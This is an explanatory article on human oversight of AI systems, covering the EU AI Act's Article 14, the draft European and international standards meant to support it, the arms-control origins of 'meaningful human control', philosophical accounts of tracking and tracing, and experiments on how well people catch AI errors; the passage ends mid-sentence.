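# Technical standards for human oversight of AI and meaningful human control

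## What is human oversight of AI, and where do standards for it stand?

Human oversight of AI means that assigned people monitor an AI system while it is in use and can intervene to reduce its risks. Examples include a recruiter who checks a CV-sorting tool's rejections before the emails go out and a technician who watches a fleet of warehouse robots from a desk with a stop button.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to ensure that people can oversee every "high-risk" system they sell. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include tools for recruitment and for managing workers, credit scoring, exam scoring, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. A single article of five paragraphs sets the oversight requirements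 for all of them. It specifies no response times or error rates, and its only number is how many people must confirm a biometric match.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but as of early December 2026 they do not yet do so. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, and the legal duty starts to apply in December 2027.

### Monitoring and intervening

Human oversight of AI broadly consists of monitoring a system and controlling it. A draft guide from ISO/IEC (2025), the two worldwide bodies that write standards for industry and for electrical technology, equates oversight with "human control and monitoring" of AI systems.

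Monitoring means following what the system does closely enough to notice when something is going wrong. The overseer, the person assigned to the job, reads outputs, watches for alarms and compares the results with what they know of the case. Intervening means changing what happens next by rejecting an output, correcting it, taking over the task or stopping the system. Oversight requires both, because a person who sees an error can't correct it without the power to act, and a manager with the authority to switch a system off won't know when to do so if they never look at it.

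In the definition, "assigned" also excludes a colleague who happens to spot a mistake, and "in use" excludes the testing a developer does before release, however thorough.

Organisations combine the two activities in roughly three ways, depending on when the person comes in.

One form of oversight is approval of each output, which engineers often call having a human "in the loop". The system makes a recommendation, which takes effect only when a person agrees, as when a loan officer signs off every refusal. The main advantage is that the recommendation waits if the person does nothing. The drawback is that the work grows with the number of outputs, so a busy overseer has good reason to speed up until approval becomes a reflex.

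Under supervision, also called having a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The technician with the robots is a supervisor. Here, if the person does nothing, the system's action goes ahead. Protection therefore depends entirely on the person noticing a problem in time and on the controls working in the time that remains.

In review afterwards, the system acts first, and a person later checks its decisions, or a sample of them, to correct individual cases and change how the system runs. One reviewer can cover a very large number of decisions this way, but the method suits only harm that people can undo. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused loan application, for example, but later review cannot undo an injury such as a crushed hand. Review counts as oversight only if the reviewer can act on the findings, for instance by reversing decisions or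 suspending a system that is still running. Writing an annual audit that nobody acts on does not fit the definition.

These distinctions are less clear in real workplaces. A recruiter who accepts 400 rejections with one click has formally approved each one but provided less oversight than a reviewer who reads twenty of them properly a week later. A rule that only names an arrangement therefore leaves much of what the person must do unspecified.

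### How a standard gets its legal force

A technical standard is a document in which experts, working through a recognised body, set out an agreed way of making or doing something. In the drafting rules that ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies follow, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim that it follows the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation may depart from and still make that claim, so a document written wholly in "should" is guidance. For example, a hypothetical clause might say that "the overseer shall be able to stop the system from the main screen". An assessor could check the main screen and fail an organisation whose system could not be stopped from there. If the clause said "should", the assessor could still check but would have no grounds to fail the organisation.

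Following a standard is normally voluntary, but EU product law adds an incentive. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, traces this incentive to the "New Approach" of 1985. Since then, legislators have limited EU product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support a particular law.

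CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are responsible for writing the standards for the AI Act. They set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, including human oversight, risk management, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. The committee drafts a text, national standards bodies put it out for public enquiry and vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the resulting standard. The Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

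That reference creates the presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, presumes that a high-risk system built to a cited standard meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not meet the requirements. An annex to each cited standard shows the extent of its coverage by mapping its clauses to the articles they support.

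An authority can rebut the presumption. A provider can also ignore the standard and use its own evidence to prove compliance, though this is harder and less certain. The presumption applies only to the system and its maker, so a hospital that buys a conforming product does not gain a presumption that its own staff oversee the product properly.

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, *Article 41* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, under set conditions, to write "common specifications" itself and adopt them by implementing act. The Commission has so far preferred to wait for CEN and CENELEC.

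### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, defines a provider as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rules in the version of 27 July 2026, which marks no change from the original wording.

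**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, so a second AI model that checks the first does not satisfy the paragraph by itself. The Act does not define "effectively". Langer, Lazar and Baum argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that it remains hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. They also expect compliance tests to be complex, and cite research suggesting that oversight duties are particularly hard to test.

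**Paragraph 2** states the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers both use for the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from that purpose but that a provider could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. A plausible example is a manager using scores from a shift-planning tool to decide whom to dismiss. The paragraph singles out risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is thus partly a backstop for errors that earlier safeguards have missed, which are unlikely to be easy to catch.

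Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Before selling the system, the provider must identify these measures and either build them in, where technically feasible, or leave them for the deployer to carry out. It may also do both. For example, the provider could build in a stop control, and the deployer could require a senior nurse to look at every low-priority triage score. The preamble to the Act goes a little further on built-in measures. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* refers to operational constraints that the system cannot override and to a system that responds to its human operator, "where appropriate".

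**Paragraph 4** is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able:

- to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
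- to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- to intervene in its operation or halt it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes to rest in a safe state, a condition that neither causes nor leads to harm or loss of control.

The first three abilities are for monitoring and the last two are for intervening. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that one of them matters little for its product. For example, a stop button is very useful on a robot arm, but for a tool that ranks job applicants once a week, the ability to reverse a ranking is more useful.

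The provider must make each item on the list possible. Under this wording, the provider still complies if an overseer could have overridden a bad output but did not. The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five in this respect, since a person can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

The article does not require any one of the three arrangements for high-risk systems in general. Its "stop" button suits supervision, and the power to "reverse" an output allows for review afterwards.

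Paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, is the exception because it requires human approval of each output. When such a system identifies a match, the deployer may not act or make a decision on that basis until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes this as an enhanced requirement and allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption may therefore weaken protection in the fields where a false match can do a person the most damage.

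#### What falls to the deployer

The provider must supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign people to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If deployers have reason to think that even correct use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where these are under their control. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

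When a company buys a CV-sorting tool, for example, the provider must supply a screen that shows recruiters what a ranking is based on and lets them restore rejected applicants, and instructions explaining where the tool performs badly. The company must choose the recruiters, train them and let them overrule the tool without justifying each decision to a manager.

Suppose the company also gives its recruiters twenty seconds per applicant. If the instructions call for a careful reading of each file, the company is probably in breach. If they say nothing about time, the case is much less clear. The duty to provide "necessary support" might cover it, but Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's measures. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the tool's mistakes the recruiters catch, and gaps like these are the reason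 for wanting a standard.

### The documents and where they stand

Several documents cover human oversight, and they differ considerably in how binding they are. The draft stages below come from the catalogue of the German standards institute, DIN (2026), from DIN's separate entry for the international draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), and from a Luxembourg status list from July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The prefix "prEN" means a draft European standard, and "DIS" means a draft international standard.

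| Document | Kind | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft European standard in support of the AI Act | DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026; German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105, human oversight of AI systems | Draft international guidance | Ballot opened on 24 November 2025; German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026; still under development in July 2026 |
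| ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, controllability of automated AI systems | International technical specification | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023, AI management system | International standard open to certification | Published |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Voluntary US framework | Published in January 2023 |

The most important document for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, the third part of an "AI trustworthiness framework" whose other parts cover logging and transparency. A JTC 21 working group on foundational and societal aspects is responsible for it. Because the document has to support a legal requirement, it needs clauses that an assessor can check, worded with "shall".

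After an enquiry, the committee works through the comments, and the draft ordinarily goes to a separate formal vote. According to a second-hand summary on Longterm Wiki, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 that let AI standards due by the end of 2026 skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. It is unclear from the summary whether the human oversight draft will qualify.

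DIS 42105 applies to organisations of every type and covers the whole life cycle of an AI system, whereas Article 14 is concerned with the period of use. It is guidance, so it sets no requirements that an organisation could fail to meet. European bodies can adopt international standards as their own, and the Commission says it prefers to build on them, but only where they fit the Act.

The draft extends TS 8200, which covers controllability, meaning how a person or another system can take control of an automated AI system and hand control back. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification (TS) when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard.

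ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage its AI activities rather than how any particular product should work, and a company can be certified to it. Its guidance on responsible use suggests human oversight measures, such as reviewers with the authority to override a system's decisions. But a slide from *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), by the British standards body BSI, describes the standard's controls as "selectable", meaning that a company picks those that its own risk assessment calls for. Two certified companies may therefore oversee similar systems quite differently. The Commission has also concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires of providers, and asked for a new European standard instead.

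The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists outcomes for organisations to pursue, several of them about oversight. These include defining who does what when people and AI systems work together, documenting oversight processes, and having ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. Following the framework brings no certificate and no legal presumption of compliance. It is a useful checklist for a company starting from nothing, but it leaves the company to assess how well its overseers perform.

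### Missed deadlines and new dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed.

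By then the high-risk rules were less than a year from taking effect, and European Union legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble lists the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons.

EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, gives 8 July 2026 as the date of signature for the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the regulation's title uses the same date. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption, but that cannot be right, because a footnote in the final text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

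The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. They will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI that is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Under the regulation, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

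Older systems get more time, possibly indefinitely. If a provider has lawfully placed even one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, further units stay outside the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore go on using a hiring tool that went on the market in early 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change, and providers that update their software every few weeks may find the exemption hard to keep.

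The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This is in slight tension with Article 26, which requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. For those people, the more specific duty in Article 26 presumably prevails.

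Only one harmonised standard has been completed so far. EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI providers, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions human oversight among the matters the standard addresses. However, EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation and does not replace a standard for Article 14. As of October 2026, the Parliament's researchers listed all the other requested standards as under development.

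EN 18286 offers a rough guide to the timing of the remaining standards. It entered public enquiry in autumn 2025, was adopted about nine months later, and reached the Official Journal three months after that. At that pace, the human oversight standard would appear in spring 2027 and gain its presumption of conformity in the summer, a few months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. But one precedent is weak evidence, and the committee could easily need longer to agree on what people must be able to notice and do than on how a company keeps its records. The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency about how the standards are developed, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

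The new dates do not move if the standard is late again. Providers would then have to show without it that people can effectively oversee their systems. Commission guidelines might help, since the amended Act provides for them on both Article 14 and Article 26, but following them would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

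## What makes human control meaningful?

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight. Much of the thinking about what a person needs to oversee a machine is found in discussions of "meaningful human control". This means that people can shape what a system does and can fairly be held responsible for it, which takes more than being present or giving formal approval. The term comes from a dispute about weapons.

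### A phrase from arms control

*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, argues that a person always sets some parameters of a mission and that this alone is not enough for meaningful human control. It compares two conflicting positions that the British government held on armed drones in 2013. A defence minister had told parliament that weapons systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, if its controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

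It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and gave three requirements. Planners and operators need adequate information about the target area, the reason a system has suggested a target, the mission's aims and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

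Article 36 (2016), which says it coined the phrase "meaningful human control", later based it on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Together, the premises imply that humans must have control and that it must be substantial. The second premise applies more easily to civilian uses, since it also describes a recruiter who accepts 400 recommended rejections with one click.

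The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, held a meeting on it in May 2014. Two years later Human Rights Watch (2016) saw "emerging agreement" that it should be a central point of discussion, but members had not agreed on a rule. Article 36 (2015) told delegates that it would be very difficult to show meaningful human control over fully autonomous weapons. However, a government that wanted such weapons could accept the phrase and interpret it more loosely.

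The United States preferred its own wording. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) repeats the sentence with "shall" changed to "will". The think tank CNAS (2023) describes the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

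The two formulas differ in substance. A commander can exercise judgment once, when deciding to launch, and have no further influence, whereas "control" suggests that some influence lasts. "Appropriate" also lets the required level vary with the situation and sets no minimum. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for leaving such ambiguities in place. However, the directive ties its vague phrase to verification of hardware and software, realistic operational testing, and training, which would give an engineer more practical guidance than Article 36's first paper. Britain has since adopted a formula closer to the American one, "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

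The UN talks have not settled the matter. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members, who decide by consensus, failed to agree to negotiate binding rules. Instead, they gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, leaving its legal form open (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which used "meaningful human control" in the title of its statement that week, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), repeated its call for a binding treaty.

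### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven supplied one in 2018, and most later work on the subject starts from it. They drew on an older theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own, in the sense that they understand and accept it. Someone whose knee jerks when a doctor taps it is not responsible for the movement, because no reason could have kept the leg still.

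Laid out in steps, the extension to machines goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what they control, and the relevant kind of control requires a mechanism that responds to reasons and belongs to them.
2. When a machine takes part, the mechanism that produces the outcome includes the machine as well as the people who design and use it. The test therefore applies to this whole arrangement.
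3. The arrangement must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This is the **tracking** condition.
4. An arrangement could respond to reasons perfectly and still leave nobody answerable. Its behaviour must therefore trace back to at least one person, among those who design or interact with it, who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. This is the **tracing** condition.
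5. Both conditions are necessary, so an arrangement that fails either one is not under meaningful human control.

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate the two conditions and include the system's possible effects in the world among the things this person has to understand.

Whether a system tracks reasons depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, explains that the 2018 account models tracking on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would stop if there were a good reason to, and would carry on if there were not. A good record is therefore not enough to show tracking. A hospital triage tool that marks every patient as urgent is right about all the urgent ones, but it tracks nothing because its output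 would be the same whatever was wrong with them.

On a plain reading, the tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both where a system fails and their own responsibility for its use. A company doesn't meet it if its engineers know where a model fails but think of its use as somebody else's business, while its director accepts full responsibility without knowing where it fails. In a passage that *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule out systems without such a person "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

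### The responsibility gap

Tracing is meant to address what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Suppose a triage tool that keeps learning from new cases starts ranking a rare kind of stroke as low priority, and a patient dies. The nurse who followed the ranking had no way of knowing it was wrong. The developers did not choose that ranking and could not have predicted it. The hospital bought a product with good test results and followed the instructions. We normally blame people only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Everyone here fails at least one of these two conditions, yet the death was not simply bad luck, because people built the tool and chose to use it.

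A law could make the hospital compensate the family regardless of fault, but that would leave open who, if anyone, should have known better. Institutions may also fill this gap in responsibility by blaming whichever worker was most closely involved.

The 2018 account addresses the gap in advance by making an answerable person a condition of control. An organisation that can't name one before the system goes live therefore knows that this condition isn't met. The answerable person need not be the operator. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) interprets the account as allowing designers who failed to understand the system properly to be held accountable when operators are not at fault.

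Whether this closes the gap for learning systems depends on how much the designer must understand. If the designer must be able to predict particular outputs, few large AI models would qualify, and the account would close the gap mainly by ruling them out. A weaker reading, on which designers must know where their own knowledge stops, seems more sensible. That is demanding but possible. For example, a designer who knows that a tool will behave unpredictably with rare conditions, and releases it for emergency wards anyway, understands enough to be responsible for taking that risk.

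### Four conditions for the overseer

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues asked more narrowly what must be true of the individual overseer for oversight to be effective. They started from the view that oversight exists to reduce risk, and arrived at four conditions.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A recruiter who can restore a rejected application has this power, and one who can only leave a comment does not.
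- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the system, the situation and the available options.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide and then act on the decision. Exhaustion weakens this, and fear of a manager may do so too.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer actually wants to do what the role is for. Someone whose only aim is to finish by five does not meet this condition, however capable they are.

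Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together make an overseer morally responsible. In their view, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This links the two debates, because an overseer who could not fairly be blamed for a missed error, for lack of any of these three, was not an effective safeguard against it either.

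*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) later took up part of the list, citing Sterz and colleagues for the point that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the causal influence to carry it out. Both accounts are conceptual and explain what it would mean to be in control. Experiments would be needed to show whether people who meet the conditions catch more errors.

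### A clerk, a stop button and a kiln

In an eight-hour day without breaks, a benefits clerk who approves 400 recommendations to continue or stop people's payments has 72 seconds for each. If a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, that is a good reason not to stop her payments, so tracking requires that they continue. The arrangement meets this requirement only if the software takes account of hospital stays, or if the clerk reads the file, notices the stay and refuses to stop the payments.

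However, if the software is good enough, the arrangement can pass even when the clerk contributes nothing. Tracing may not depend on the clerk either, since the head of the service might understand the tool and accept responsibility for it. The office as a whole can therefore meet the 2018 account's conditions, but this doesn't show whether the clerk's approval is worth paying for.

The four conditions give a clearer answer. The approvals in this office are not effective oversight, however good the software is. The clerk has causal power, because a refusal counts. Epistemic access is doubtful, because 72 seconds may be enough for a simple file but probably not for one with a hospital letter on page nine. Self-control weakens over the day, and faster if a supervisor keeps a tally. The clerk's intentions may also shift, since a person with 400 items in the queue may well come to see the job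 as emptying the queue.

An operator may have a working stop button but be unable to tell when to press it. For example, the screen might show a warehouse robot's speed and battery level but not whether anyone is standing in its path. This operator has full causal power but no epistemic access, so the four conditions are not all met. Tracking also fails unless the robot's own sensors stop it, because a person in the aisle is a strong reason to stop and nothing else in the system would respond to it.

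Tracing leads to whoever designed the screen rather than to the operator. If that designer knew about the blind spot and accepted it, they are answerable for a bad design. If nobody noticed it, nobody understood the system properly, and tracing fails too. The provider could still cite the button, which Article 14 explicitly mentions. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create "the illusion of human control", and a working button on a useless screen can easily do so.

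Lastly, some systems run without anyone touching them. For example, a kiln in a ceramics factory runs overnight while its software adjusts the heat. The engineers have set a maximum temperature, tested the software against every fault they could think of, and fitted a valve that cuts the gas if the kiln gets too hot. The two accounts really differ in this case. The kiln satisfies tracking because it responds to the engineers' reasons for wanting it hot but not too hot. It satisfies tracing because the engineer who signed it off understands it and accepts responsibility for it. On the 2018 account, the kiln is therefore probably under meaningful human control even when the building is empty.

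Nobody monitors the kiln, so it has no human oversight, and the four conditions have no overseer to apply to. Control can therefore be meaningful without oversight, which is a problem for treating the two terms as synonyms. If the kiln's software counted as high-risk, good design alone would not satisfy Article 14, which covers oversight while a system is in use.

### Objections to the concept

#### Whose reasons count?

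Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but in a workplace those people can disagree. For example, a packer may want the robots to slow down while the shift manager wants the lorry loaded by six.

According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio replied by sorting reasons by their distance from the action. Proximal reasons are narrow and immediate, such as the intention to brake now or to send this draft. Distal reasons are people's longer-term plans and values. A system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail the distal ones, as when a robot obeys a manager's every "faster" command even though the manager also wants nobody hurt.

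This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle which reasons should take priority. A further reply in the same paper is that tracking concerns normative reasons, the ones people ought to act on, and not merely the motives that move them. The manager's hurry then doesn't count just because the manager feels it. But somebody now has to decide which reasons people ought to have, and a committee of engineers is poorly placed to do that from first principles.

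Legislators have already decided part of this for them. Article 14's aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Loading the lorry on time is not one of those aims, though they don't settle every dispute between the packer and the manager.

#### Is control without intervention really control?

Many people will feel that the kiln case stretches the idea of control too far. To them, nobody controls a kiln when nobody is there, and "control by design" sounds like an excuse for removing the night staff. Article 36 argued similarly in 2013 that setting a mission's parameters was not enough for meaningful human control.

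The defence is that, on the 2018 account, control is a relation between people's reasons and a system's behaviour, and does not have to be an activity. For example, a shop owner who has trained the staff well and given them sensible rules controls the shop even while asleep.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, take a position in between. They want control built in before, during and after use. Because some systems operate faster than people can, they accept that "another system, process, or human" may have the capacity for timely intervention, and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. But a person must still start the system while the information behind that decision is relevant, and it must be possible to identify people who could have acted and did not. The kiln meets these conditions if the engineer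 checks the conditions each evening before switching it on, but probably not if somebody switched it on in March and forgot about it.

Article 36 explains that, in environments of equal complexity, a machine that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and so less under control. People and objects enter and leave the area, and the commander's aims may change after the machine starts operating. Some ship-mounted anti-missile systems already fire automatically. The usual argument that their use is lawful relies on operators who understand the sensors and restrict where and for how long the systems run.

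So control without intervention does seem to be real control, but only while the relevant reasons are ones the designers foresaw. Limits set at the design stage can't account for reasons the designers missed, and a person on the spot is valuable mainly for responding to those.

#### Is the phrase too vague to regulate with?

Article 36 argues that critics should focus on listing what human control consists of, rather than on the word "meaningful", because every proposed alternative, whether "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary", is just as vague until someone defines the control it describes. In a later paper, Article 36 called the phrase "meaningful human control" a "placeholder". The group lists four elements of such control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely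 human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability.

The argument that "meaningful human control" is no vaguer than the alternatives works well as a reply to the Pentagon, whose phrase "appropriate levels" has had no precise definition since 2012. It is a weaker defence of using the phrase in law, because a phrase can be no vaguer than the alternatives and still be unusable. Thirteen years after the first paper, governments still have no agreed definition. The consensus rule and the interests of the large military powers explain some of that delay, but probably not all of it.

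A vague term can still be usable. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for generations, working out what it requires case by case. But an assessor applying a technical standard has to reach a verdict before any court has ruled, and it isn't clear what form that verdict should take. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the idea of meaningful human control to scientific research, finds it unclear whether the 2018 account makes control all-or-nothing. Article 36 clearly treats control as a matter of degree. Its elements together determine the extent of control, and each has its own test of sufficiency, but the group leaves states to negotiate the thresholds.

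"Meaningful human control" is useful as an aim but too vague to serve as a clause in a standard. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same machine meets the requirement that "the operator shall have meaningful control." Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer four properties that are more concrete, intended to connect the philosophy with design work.

### "Meaningful" and "effective"

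The campaign group Article 36 rejected the word "effective" on the grounds that it is driven by outcomes, whereas "meaningful" implies human meaning "rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic". EU legislators later chose "effective", which was probably sensible for a law about products because outcomes can be measured.

Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

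Human control can be meaningful without being an effective safeguard, and the reverse is also possible. A radiologist may have plenty of time, full authority and a thorough understanding of a scan-reading tool, yet still miss most of the faint tumours that the tool misses because they are very hard to see. Her control is meaningful because she can shape the result and can fairly be asked to explain it, but she is not an effective safeguard against those particular errors. A temporary worker, by contrast, may reject every loan above a certain amount because a card on the desk says to. If the lending tool tends to make mistakes on large loans, this may prevent a lot of harm, but the worker has no idea why and could not fairly answer for any of it.

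A standard that required only effectiveness would accept the temporary worker and might reject the radiologist. That is defensible if the aim is to prevent harm, but it does not address who can fairly be held accountable when harm occurs anyway. A standard that required only meaningful control could approve conscientious, well-informed people who catch few errors.

Much of what a standard could require would both help people catch errors and make it fairer to hold them accountable for the errors they miss. Examples include a screen that shows what a recommendation is based on, enough time per case, and the authority to refuse. Fitting intentions are harder to secure through a product, because an interface cannot make a person want to find mistakes, and the employer decides whether a clerk's bonus depends on clearing the queue.

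## How reliably do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

People catch some of an AI system's mistakes but miss many others, and they also reject a fair amount of correct output. Both problems vary a lot by task, but experiments from 2025 and 2026, several of them with working professionals, give little reason to think that having a competent person check the output is enough.

Judging an overseer requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer rejects. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a recruiter who rejects every recommendation has a perfect hit rate but provides no useful oversight.

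### Recent experiments

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). In hiring and lending scenarios, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. According to the Commission's summary, participants were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination.

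Discrimination is a hard error to catch because it usually shows up as a pattern over many decisions. A single biased recommendation may look reasonable to someone who sees one applicant at a time.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a much more obvious error. They showed teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and randomly labelled the grader as a person or an AI. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part, and describes one example in which work worth eight points was given five and the screen showed everything a teacher needed to notice the error. Teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand when they believed an AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Because the labels were random, they must have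 caused the difference.

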